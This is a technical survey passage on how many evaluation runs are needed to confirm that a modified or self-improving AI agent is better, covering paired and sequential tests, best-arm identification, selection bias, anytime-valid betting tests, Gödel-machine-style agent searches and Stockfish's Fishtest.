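Correcting a known bias without collecting trusted grades is riskier. For example, LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, so one might adjust for length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this adjustment helped on one dataset. On another, where people also rated longer summaries higher, the share of the best candidates recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43 with the adjustment.

### Fewer tasks and smaller experiments

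Tasks that both versions always pass or always fail add no information to a paired test. Suppose all the disagreements come from a share f of the tasks, and the developer can tell which ones. On those tasks alone, the gap is Δ/f and the disagreement rate is d/f, so the lower bound on runs falls to f times its former value. In the AgentLens experiment, repeated runs gave mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios, so testing only those would halve the number of runs. But a developer who drops the other half will not notice if the candidate starts to fail tasks that its predecessor always passed.

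More ambitious methods use the past results of many models to choose a small set of tasks. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' MMLU scores from 100 chosen questions, with an average error of under 2 points. That is accurate enough for a rough idea of a model's ability, but it may not be enough to distinguish two models whose scores differ by one point.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested such methods on recorded answers from hundreds of models. They measured how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a subset to put them in the same order at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 20 points for a random subset, 12.5 for the tinyBenchmarks method and about 3 for the best method. From about 250 questions upward, random subsets did about as well as chosen ones, and both were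 reliable for gaps of about 2 points. Careful selection therefore helps most when the gap is large, but the developer needs few runs in that case anyway.

For two models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, no ten-question subset ranked the models correctly more than 65% of the time. Random subsets of 500 questions ranked them correctly more than 90% of the time. That is higher than the 74% for 500 independent runs of each system because both models answer the same questions and each has only one recorded answer per question. These percentages measure agreement with the full benchmark, which can itself rank the models incorrectly.

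*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting the missing scores, using 19 benchmarks. All relied on the new model resembling those already tested, and few beat the plain average of a random sample when the new model was stronger than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails where developers most need it, on new models of unknown ability. A slightly edited agent may resemble its predecessor closely enough for its overall score to be predictable, but the prediction will then be nearly the same for both versions, so the small difference between them still has to be measured on tasks they actually attempt.

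Small training experiments pose a similar problem. A developer might test a new training procedure on a model a hundredth of the intended size and assume that the result carries over. If the gap between the new and old procedures is twice as large in the small model, the test needs only a quarter as many training runs, and each run takes far less compute. But if the procedure that wins in the small model is worse at full size, repeating the small experiment only makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. If one in ten procedures that win at small scale lose at full scale, even a perfect small-scale test is wrong about 10% of the procedures it selects, and only full-scale training can lower that rate.

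### The savings at smaller gaps

The table gives the bound on runs for δ = 0.05 and success rates near 50%.

| What the developer does | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs of both systems | 42,400 | 4.2 million |
| Runs only the candidate, knowing the current system's mean | 10,600 | 1.06 million |
| Same tasks, d fixed at 0.1 | 8,480 | 848,000 |
| Same tasks, d always ten times the gap | 8,480 | 84,800 |
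| Same tasks, candidate never loses one (d = Δ) | 610 | 6,100 |

Knowing the current system's mean, allocating runs unequally, and using a corrected judge each reduce the number of runs needed by a factor that doesn't depend on the gap between the systems. Pairing does the same when the disagreement rate is fixed. With any of these methods, a gap one-tenth as large still requires a hundred times as many runs. In the last two rows, the number of runs grows more slowly than the inverse square of the gap because the systems disagree less often as the gap shrinks.

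That is realistic for a bug fix in a deterministic program, because the fix changes the result only on inputs that trigger the bug. A language model agent's runs vary randomly, so d stays near 2W however small the edit is.

For some edits, a developer can get around this by sharing runs between the two versions. Suppose the edit changes only the internal code of a tool that the agent calls on 2% of tasks. The two versions behave identically until the first call, so the developer can use one run for both and split it in two only when the agent calls the tool. If the two branches then disagree half the time, d is 0.01. Confirming a gap of 0.1 points would take about 42,400 tasks, with a second branch on about 850 of them, instead of the 848,000 runs needed at d = 0.1.

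## Finding an improvement among many candidates

A self-improving system often has several possible changes to choose from. Say the current system solves 50% of tasks and an agent has written ten modified versions of it. One version would solve 53%, four would solve 52%, and the other five are damaged and would solve 43%. The developer doesn't know which is which.

Kaufmann and colleagues extend the reversed-world argument to any number of arms by changing one arm at a time. If one of the damaged versions really solved slightly more than 53%, with everything else unchanged, only runs of that version could reveal it. So the version needs a minimum number of runs of its own. The same goes for every other inferior version, and for the best one, which might really be slightly worse than the second best. Adding up these minimums gives, for normal scores and any δ up to 0.15,

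$$\mathbb{E}[\text{runs}]\;\ge\;\left(\sum_{a=1}^{K}\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_a^2}\right)\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

Here Δₐ is the gap between version a and the best version. For the best version, it is the gap to the second best. For other score distributions, 1/KL replaces each 2σ²/Δₐ². The table applies the formula to the example, with δ = 0.05.

| Version | Gap | Fewest runs each | Fewest runs in total |
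|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate (53%) | 1 point | 10,600 | 10,600 |
| Four near-ties (52%) | 1 point | 10,600 | 42,400 |
| Current system (50%) | 3 points | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Five damaged versions (43%) | 10 points | 106 | 530 |

The total is about 54,700 runs, and 97% of them go to the best candidate and those nearly tied with it. A hundred more damaged versions would require no more extra runs than one more near-tie.

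A developer who only wants an improvement has little reason to spend runs distinguishing a 53% version from a 52% one. If the procedure may return any version within 2 points of the best, every acceptable version here is better than the current system, and Kaufmann and colleagues' bound falls to about 11,400 runs.

### How to divide the runs

The sum of separate costs is a valid bound, but it is too low because it never considers worlds in which two systems move at once. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found the exact bound by treating the problem as one of allocation. Let wₐ be the share of runs that goes to version a. For any choice of shares, some world with a different winner is the hardest to rule out. The best shares make the evidence against that world as strong as possible:

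$$\frac{1}{T^*}=\max_{w}\;\min_{\text{reversed worlds}}\;\sum_{a} w_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu_a'),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{runs}]\ge T^*\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

The hardest worlds are those in which one rival catches up with the leader. The two meet at a success rate between their own, closer to that of whichever has more runs, and all other versions stay where they are. For normal scores, each run then contributes on average

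$$\frac{w_1 w_a}{w_1+w_a}\cdot\frac{\Delta_a^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

to the evidence that leader 1 is better than rival a. If this is larger for one rival than for another, the developer can move some runs from the first to the second and strengthen the weakest comparison. At the best split, the evidence against every rival is therefore equal.

In the example, the best candidate should get 33% of the runs, each near-tie 16%, the current system 1.3% and each damaged version 0.1%. The best candidate gets about twice as many runs as a near-tie because its runs count in all ten comparisons. The exact bound is about 97,200 runs. Garivier and Kaufmann show that, for normal scores, the exact bound lies between the simple sum and twice that sum.

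Dividing the runs equally among all eleven versions would raise the minimum to about 233,000. Equal division can waste far more runs when there are more versions. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) shows that for some problems the advantage of adaptive sampling grows as a power of the number of arms.

The ideal shares depend on the true success rates, which the developer doesn't know. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates these rates as it runs. It repeatedly calculates which shares would be ideal if the scores so far were exactly right, and chooses the next run to keep the actual shares close to those. It also gives every version a minimum number of runs, because a good candidate that failed its first few tasks might otherwise never be tried again. Garivier and Kaufmann report that the rule without this minimum does sometimes fail. The algorithm stops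 when the likelihood ratio favoring the highest scorer over each rival has passed a threshold, and it selects that version.

Track-and-Stop is guaranteed to match the lower bound as δ goes to zero only when there is a single best version. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts the algorithm to ties, but the experimenter has to know in advance how many versions tie for best.

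### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates with 500 independent runs each, and every candidate has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 54%, which is 4 points above its true success rate.

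If the current system also has 500 runs and is equally good, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 20 candidates outscores it, because each of the 21 equal systems has only a 1 in 21 chance of coming first.

Candidates' true success rates usually differ a little, so picking the highest scorer does help, but by far less than its lead in the scores. If those rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest scorer will appear about 4.6 points better than the average candidate but will really be only 0.8 points better.

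Testing all candidates on the same tasks reduces the bias. If 20 small edits of one agent are equally good and the within-task variance is 0.06, the winner scores on average about 2 points above the mean of the others.

### Exploring first and verifying afterwards

The developer can remove this bias by testing the winner again and ignoring its earlier score. The new runs played no part in the choice, so luck is as likely to lower their score as to raise it. The new runs should also use new tasks, because part of the winner's lead may come from tasks that happened to suit it.

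Karnin's *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (2016) builds a general method on this idea. The first stage searches for a good arm and may fail with a constant probability, such as one third. The second stage checks that arm at the strict error level δ. If the check fails, the search starts again. Only the second stage needs more samples as δ shrinks, so at very small δ the total number of samples is close to the number needed for checking alone.

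Searching for an answer and then checking it separately saves runs when checking is easier than finding. In *dueling bandits*, for example, each observation is a contest between two arms, so twenty arms make 190 possible pairs. As *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) explains, for each losing arm the search finds a rival that beats it. The check then only has to confirm those 19 results.

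In published reviews (NIPS, 2016), reviewers of Karnin's paper liked the idea but pointed out that the paper had no experiments and bounded only the average number of samples. One added that designing an efficient check requires knowing the problem's exact structure.

In an ordinary best-arm problem, proving that the winner is best means ruling out every rival, so confirming the winner isn't much easier than finding it. But a developer who only wants to improve on the current system can compare the winner with that system alone. Suppose one of 20 candidates is 5 points better than the current system and the other 19 are equal to it. Running each candidate 500 times takes 10,000 runs, and the better candidate scores highest about 64% of the time. A fresh comparison with the current system, with a false acceptance rate of 1.25% and an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, takes another 3,800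 runs.

If the developer allows up to four such rounds, the total chance of false acceptance stays below 5%. The procedure finds and confirms the good candidate about 94% of the time and uses about 25,000 runs on average. Testing all 20 candidates against the current system in one large experiment, also with a total false acceptance rate of 5%, requires about 56,000 runs for an 80% chance of confirming the good one.

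### When few proposals are improvements

An agent can keep proposing changes as long as someone pays for them, so there may be no fixed list of candidates. Let ρ now be the fraction of proposals that are improvements. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, study a version of this problem with an endless supply of coins. A fraction ρ of the coins are "heavy" and land heads slightly more often than the rest. They aim to find a coin that is heavy with probability at least 1 − δ, in as few tosses as possible.

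Their optimal rule is to always toss the coin with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the coin's results if it is heavy divided by their probability if it isn't. An untossed coin has a ratio of 1, so a coin goes back in the bag as soon as its ratio drops below 1. The search ends when a coin's ratio reaches (1 − ρ)(1 − δ)/(ρδ), because by Bayes' theorem that coin is then heavy with probability 1 − δ. If ρ and δ are both 5%, the required ratio is 361.

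For small enough δ, the average number of tosses is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}+\log\frac{(1-\rho)(1-\delta)}{\rho\,\delta}\right).$$

The first term accounts for the search. Telling a useless candidate from a good one takes on the order of σ²/Δ² runs, and the developer must test about 1/ρ candidates to find one improvement, so the number of search runs is roughly proportional to 1/(ρΔ²). The second term accounts for confirming the find, which the developer does only once. If one proposal in 20 is an improvement and δ = 0.05, the two terms in the brackets are 19 and 5.9. If one in 100 is an improvement, they are 99 and 7.5.

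For a one-point gap around a success rate of 50%, the factor in front of the brackets is a little under 5,000 runs. Finding a one-point improvement when one proposal in 20 is that good therefore takes about 110,000 runs. The optimal rule would drop about half of the candidates after their first failed task and go through well over a thousand candidates. This is sensible only if new candidates take no work to produce. If the agent needs an hour to write each one, the developer should give each a longer trial.

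Giving every candidate the same number of runs takes many more runs in total. In this example, even the best test size requires nearly 800,000 runs, because candidates that do very badly early on still get the full test. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, prove that fixed-size testing needs more runs by a factor of at least order log(1/ρ). If the tests are too short, the total number of runs grows as 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ.

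Chandrasekaran and Karp's rule requires knowing ρ and both success rates exactly. Jamieson and colleagues give adaptive algorithms that do without some or all of this information and still come within logarithmic factors of a lower bound of order 1/(ρΔ²). Lacking this information is a bigger problem for fixed-size testing, because when the rates are unknown and close together, a few good candidates among many bad ones can look just like a uniform group with a slightly higher success rate.

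These results assume that each proposal is drawn independently from the same distribution. But a self-modifying agent's proposals form a family tree. Each version inherits most of its code from its parent and may itself write the next change, so ρ can differ between branches.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, whether or not it scores higher than its parent. It chooses parents from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few children, but every archived agent can be chosen.

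On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another 50. It goes on to another 140 only if it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two of the archive. Broken agents therefore use 10 runs instead of 200. An agent with a true solve rate of 50% on such tasks would miss the 40% threshold about 8% of the time, and one with a true solve rate of 35% would pass it about 17% of the time.

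Over 80 iterations, with one new agent in each, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%. The first agent's score hardly changed, while the best agent's fell by 7 points. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the drop is not much more than one standard error for a sample of 50 tasks. The best agent's score on the full benchmark is still more than double the first agent's. One search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and had what Zhang and colleagues call significant API costs.

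Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only higher scorers would have discarded them and lost all their descendants, including the best agent. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. It did worse on both benchmarks.

### The Huxley–Gödel Machine

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's own score is a poor guide to whether it should be the next parent. The paper instead judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade score is the clade's total successes divided by its total runs. If an agent solved 12 of 30 tasks and its descendants solved 90 of 150, its clade score is 102/180, or 57%. A mediocre agent can therefore rank above a better one if its descendants perform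 much better. The clade score is also less noisy than the agent's own score because it uses many more runs.

Their Theorem 1 gives the theoretical case for this. It defines an agent's *clade metaproductivity* as the expected quality of the final agent chosen from its clade once the budget has run out. Anyone who knew this quantity exactly could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The proof is that a machine choosing between a parent and its child, with no way to return to earlier versions, should pick the one with the higher expected quality of the final agent, and clade metaproductivity is that expected quality.

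The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that each modification uses one unit of a known budget, and that repeated trials of an agent on a task have the same expected result at any time. It also assumes that proofs use none of the budget and that the machine is given every agent's true performance, so it doesn't account for the effort of measuring agents. The practical system estimates clade metaproductivity from a few noisy runs. Its estimate is an average over the clade, whereas the theorem concerns the clade's best agent. Running high-scoring agents more often brings the average closer to the best agent's score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

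The system chooses its runs by *Thompson sampling*. It draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that the agent's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few runs has a wide range, so it still gets an occasional chance after a poor start. The system uses each clade's results to choose a parent and each agent's own results to choose which agent to test. It gives the chosen agent only one task before drawing again, and it increasingly favors the leaders toward the end of the budget.

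The method creates a new agent whenever the number of runs so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 runs, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 runs each. At the end, it selects the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate, which guards against picking one that got lucky on a few tasks.

Wang and colleagues gave their Huxley–Gödel Machine and two other systems 800 runs each, starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The final agent from the Huxley–Gödel Machine solved 56.7% (34 tasks), and the one from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3% (32 tasks). The self-improving coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues, which ran into repeated errors partway through, finished at 50.0% (30 tasks). These differences are well within the noise. The difference in computing time is clearer. The Huxley–Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours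 and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, partly because the former ran tests and modifications in parallel. All the experiments together cost about $5,000.

A longer search of 8,000 runs, on all 500 tasks, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The winner was chosen from many versions scored on those same tasks, so some of this gain is probably selection bias. Wang and colleagues also tested it on another benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, limited to the 207 tasks the search had never used. It solved 40.1% of them, against 34.8% for the original agent. This estimate is free of selection bias, but a gain of 11 tasks in 207 is only about 1.1 standard errors if the runs were independent.

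### Better at the task or better at improving

A coding agent that modifies its own code is doing a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. If they are right, the developer needs to measure only the coding score.

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that an agent's own score predicts the best score among its descendants. On the SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tree and 0.44 in the tree of Robeyns and colleagues' agent. In the Huxley–Gödel Machine's tree, clade scores, which pool the results of an agent and its descendants, had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score, even after excluding the agent itself and the branch that contained that descendant.

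The low correlations do not prove that coding and self-improvement are different abilities, because noise in an agent's score weakens its correlation with anything else. A clade score has less noise because it pools more runs. The best descendant's score is also a maximum of noisy scores. But if the abilities do differ, a developer cannot find out which of two agents is the better improver just by running them more times. The developer has to let both produce descendants and test those.

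Suppose one agent's children are on average 1 point better than another's, and the true success rates of each agent's children have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each child is a single noisy observation of its parent's ability. Even if the developer could measure every child perfectly, the two-system bound would require about 150 children for δ = 0.05. With 50 runs per child, it requires about 1,000 children and 50,000 runs. Comparing two agents' own scores at the same 1-point gap requires 42,400 runs and no children.

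Measuring longer-term effects takes even longer, because the benefit of a better improver may appear only after several generations, so one observation is a whole line of descent. Zhang and colleagues compared their system, in which improved agents write the modifications, with a version in which the original agent wrote all of them. That version's gains tapered off early, while the full system kept improving. Each observation in this comparison is an entire search, which takes about two weeks on SWE-bench.

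The amount of evaluation needed to confirm an improvement matters most for systems that can rewrite their own method of improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable. A change to that procedure may not affect the current agent's score, in which case the only evidence about the change comes from the agents that the modified procedure later produces.

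## Acceptance tests that can stop early

A developer who commits to 62,000 runs will carry out all of them, even if the candidate fails nearly every task in the first thousand. A *sequential test* checks the evidence after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The developer has to choose the stopping rule beforehand. An ordinary significance test is a poor stopping rule because it assumes the data are checked only once.

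### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Suppose a developer knows that the current system succeeds 50% of the time, and wants to know whether the candidate succeeds 53% of the time or only 50%. Wald's test keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio between these two rates. As calculated earlier, each success adds 0.0583 and each failure subtracts 0.0619. The test accepts the candidate when the total rises to the first of these thresholds, and rejects it when the total falls to the second:

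$$\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Here α is the allowed probability of accepting a 50% candidate, and β is the allowed probability of rejecting a 53% candidate. If both are 5%, the thresholds are log 19 and −log 19, or ±2.94.

A sequence of scores that brings the total to the upper threshold of 2.94 is 19 times as probable for a 53% candidate as for a 50% one, so a 50% candidate reaches the threshold a nineteenth as often. The 53% candidate reaches it 95% of the time, so the 50% candidate reaches it 5% of the time.

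The test takes about 1,470 runs on average, whichever of the two success rates is true. A fixed-size test with the same error probabilities takes about 3,000. The sequential test takes longest when the candidate's true rate is 51.5%, because the total then has no tendency to rise or fall, but it still averages only about 2,400 runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) recommends the test for checking whether an agent's pass rate has dropped below a required level. It cites Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer runs on average at either rate.

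The test also works for the earlier case of two systems with known success rates of 50% and 51%, where only their order is in doubt. If the developer runs the systems in pairs, the total moves by 0.04 in favor of one system each time it succeeds and the other fails. The test therefore stops when one system has 74 more of these lone successes than the other. This takes about 13,300 runs on average, compared with 27,000 for a fixed-size test.

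The fourfold saving mentioned earlier is the limit as δ approaches zero. The saving is about twofold at δ = 0.05 and 3.3-fold at δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Why the saving disappears when the gap is unknown

The lead of 74 is right only for a one-point gap. If the true gap is a tenth of a point, the worse system gets 74 ahead first about 43% of the time. The developer could require a lead of 740 instead, but with an even smaller gap the worse system would again often reach that lead first.

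A test that works for every gap has to demand a larger lead the longer it runs. After t runs, divided equally between the systems, the lead that chance alone typically produces is proportional to √t. For normal scores, Kaufmann and colleagues therefore analyze rules that stop when the lead exceeds

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,t\,b_t},$$

where b_t is a threshold of at least about log(1/δ). A true gap of Δ produces an average lead of tΔ/2, which reaches this level when

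$$t=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,b_t.$$

With b_t close to log(1/δ), this is the same number of runs the fixed-size test needs. So for small δ, stopping early saves no runs over a fixed-size test that happens to have the right size for the gap. Its remaining advantage is that the developer doesn't have to guess the gap beforehand.

### The cost of looking repeatedly

Suppose two systems are equally good, and a developer declares a winner as soon as the ordinary 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. If the developer looks at the data once, the chance of declaring a false winner is 5%. It rises to about 14% if the developer looks after each of five equal batches of runs, 19% with ten looks, and 37% with a hundred. If the developer keeps testing indefinitely, a false winner is certain to appear eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that random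 fluctuations in the cumulative difference after t runs will at some point exceed any fixed multiple of √t.

To prevent this, the threshold after t runs must rise from log(1/δ) to roughly log((log t)/δ). A look after 10,001 runs uses nearly the same data as a look after 10,000, so it adds little chance of error. A look is substantially new only when the number of runs has grown by some factor, such as two, so there have been about log₂ t new looks after t runs. Dividing the error level δ among them replaces 1/δ in the threshold with roughly (log t)/δ.

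In 1970, Robbins proposed a more cautious rule with a threshold close to log(t/δ), as if every run were a new look. Its error guarantee is proven, but in simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues with means 0.01 apart, it took about three times as long as the other rules to reach comparable error rates. The formula above gives a similar ratio. At δ = 0.05, it gives about 313,000 runs for the cautious threshold and 111,000 for log((log t + 1)/δ), the threshold that kept the error below δ in simulation. If the means are 0.5 apart, it gives 56 and 36. The cautious threshold therefore adds the most runs when the means are close, which is when comparisons already need the most runs.

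Some statisticians think that repeated looks at the data need no correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian approach to evaluating language models, on the principle that a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. If a developer stops when the posterior probability that the candidate is better reaches 95%, that figure is correct on average over candidates drawn from the prior.

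If the developer stops once the candidate is 95% likely to be better, the prior has to describe the candidates reasonably well. Suppose two systems disagree on 10% of tasks and the developer looks after 500 tasks. With a flat prior, which treats huge gaps as just as plausible as tiny ones, an observed lead of 2.3 points is enough to reach 95%. With a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead has to be 4.0 points. Stopping at 95% under a flat prior amounts to looking repeatedly at an ordinary one-sided test, so it produces the same excess of false acceptances when most candidates are about as good as the current system.

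### Testing by betting

An *anytime-valid test* has an error guarantee that holds however often the developer inspects the results and whenever sampling stops. The developer can build such a test by betting imaginary money on the candidate.

Both systems attempt the same tasks. A bettor starts with wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of their current wealth on each task where exactly one system succeeds. The bettor wins the stake if the candidate succeeded and loses it otherwise. The developer accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

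With λ = ½, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. In the short sequence below, the candidate loses only the third disagreement.

| Disagreement | Candidate | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins | 1.50 |
| 2 | wins | 2.25 |
| 3 | loses | 1.13 |
| 4 | wins | 1.69 |
| 5 | wins | 2.53 |
| 6 | wins | 3.80 |
| 7 | wins | 5.70 |
| 8 | wins | 8.54 |
| 9 | wins | 12.81 |
| 10 | wins | 19.22 |
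| 11 | wins | 28.83 |

The developer accepts after the eleventh disagreement. Without the loss, the eighth would have been enough.

The guarantee holds because a candidate that is no better wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so each bet is fair or unfavorable and the average wealth can never exceed 1. If a bettor who quits on reaching 20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, and statisticians call the wealth an *e-process*.

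The betting test multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5, which is the likelihood ratio between a candidate that wins 75% of the disagreements and one that wins half of them. The logarithm of the wealth is therefore Wald's running total for those two hypotheses, but the betting test has only an upper threshold. The developer may still abandon an unpromising candidate at any time, since giving up can't cause a false acceptance.

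The stake matters greatly for small improvements. With λ = ½, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. The earlier candidate, with a one-point gain and a 10% disagreement rate, wins 55% of them. Its wealth tends to shrink and has at most about a 16% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks the developer runs. The best stake for this candidate is λ = 0.1, which would bring the wealth to 20 after about 600 disagreements, or 6,000 tasks.

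A developer who doesn't know the right stake can divide the initial wealth among several accounts with different stakes and track the total. With ten equal accounts, the total is at least a tenth of what the best of the ten stakes alone would have earned. In the example, this raises the number of tasks required from about 6,000 to at most about 10,600. If each stake is half the previous one, the number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, and the extra evidence grows with the logarithm of that number, which is the same doubly logarithmic term as in the lower bound for unknown gaps.

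### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the betting test to agents that edit their own prompts. In each round, a separate language model suggests one change to the prompt, and the agent attempts the same problems with the old and new versions. The test uses λ = ½ and δ = 0.05, and the agent keeps the old prompt unless the wealth reaches 20 before the problems run out.

The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The main experiments used 40 school mathematics problems to decide whether to accept each change and 120 new problems to audit those decisions afterwards. ZayxShawn counted an accepted change as false if accuracy on the audit problems did not rise. The baseline was a greedy rule that accepts any change that raises the score on the 40 problems.

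In one experiment, the original prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large improvement. Over five repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule accepted an average of 3.4 changes per run, 42% of them false, while PACE accepted only that removal in every run. Accuracy rose by about 57 points under both rules. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose by 54 points under the greedy rule and 74 under PACE. However, the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points, and ZayxShawn acknowledges that the difference is within the noise.

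In another experiment, the agents answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit labeled 72–100% of them false. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy as a result. PACE accepted at most one change in three runs of each model. Results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions.

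These results are good evidence against the greedy rule but weaker evidence about the value of stopping early, because in the first experiment a paired test of fixed size also accepted only the genuine improvement. PACE did use about 18% fewer problems than the greedy rule with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (1,712 compared with 2,080).

The test was also stricter than its nominal 5% level. With one pass through 40 problems, PACE can accept a candidate only if it wins at least eight more problems than it loses, a lead of 20 points. If a candidate is only as good as the old prompt and their results differ on ten problems, it would pass only by winning the first eight of those, a 0.4% chance. The low number of false acceptances is therefore unsurprising, and the test would almost always miss an improvement of a few points. When ZayxShawn made the original instruction less harmful, leaving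 about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14 on average. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

ZayxShawn advises against PACE when developers expect tiny gains and would rather accept a bad change than miss a good one. In that case, ZayxShawn suggests a higher δ or more problems. But if the candidate wins less than 63% of the disagreements, more problems won't help much unless the developer also lowers the stake.

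ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tested the method only on prompt edits with one family of models. The guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a long series of useless candidates can still produce many false acceptances.

### Stopping a benchmark partway

A developer can save more when the improvement is obvious. In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) replayed completed comparisons of pairs of agents as if each evaluation had stopped earlier. On three public benchmarks, their main rule reached the same decision as the full evaluation after 15–25% of the task outcomes. As with the benchmark subsets, this measures agreement with the full evaluation, which may itself be wrong.

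Huang and Shen warn against running the cheaper tasks first, because those tasks may not represent the rest of the benchmark. If a candidate is better at short tasks and worse at long ones, a test that starts with the short tasks may accept it before any long task has finished. Running the tasks in random order avoids this. Huang and Shen also point out that a rule can look accurate by deciding only the easy comparisons. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) notes that the savings from sequential methods depend on how difficult the comparison is.

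Stopping early also biases the measured improvement upward, because the test accepts when the candidate has been doing well. In the betting example, the candidate had won 10 of 11 disagreements when the test stopped, but its long-run share is probably lower. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that the stopping point varies between repetitions, which makes results harder to reproduce, and that users still have to decide how large a difference matters.

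Even a sequential test can be too slow for a coding agent. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system in which every self-modification must pass an anytime-valid test. But Sengupta omitted the component that tests edits to the agent's software from the live coding experiments because it took too long to run. The rest of the system raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of four or five tasks out of 52 is about one standard error if the runs were independent.

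### Stockfish

Chess programmers can easily collect many measurements, which developers of coding agents cannot do. Fishtest, the public testing system for the open-source chess engine Stockfish, plays each proposed version against the current one on contributors' computers.

According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses a generalized form of Wald's test, which replaces unknown quantities, such as how often games end in a draw, with the values that best fit the results so far. Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. This takes fewer games than treating each game separately, because some opening positions favor one side.

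The test chooses between two hypothesized values of the gain, which programmers call its bounds. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's bounds as 0 and 2 for games with short thinking times, and 0.5 and 2.5 for long ones. The bounds are −1.75 and 0.25 for changes that simplify the code. The wiki suggests wider bounds for weaker engines, up to 0 and 10.

The units are *normalized Elo*, a rating difference adjusted for the noise in the results. Two units are about 0.6% of the standard deviation of a single game's score. In the tests below, that is between 0.12 and 0.15 percentage points of score, so Stockfish's developers routinely test for gains this small. By Wald's formula, a test between 0 and 2 units takes about 160,000 games on average if the true gain equals either bound, and about 260,000 if it lies halfway between them.

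Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) and *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) record two adjustments to the engine's parameters, and *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026) records a simplification. The tests of all three changes stopped at thresholds of ±2.94, which correspond to error levels of 5%.

| Change | Thinking time | Bounds | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 18 February | Very long | 0 and 2 | 21,424 | Passed |
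| | Very long | 0.5 and 2.5 | 33,410 | Passed |
| | Short | −1.75 and 0.25 | 17,504 | Failed |
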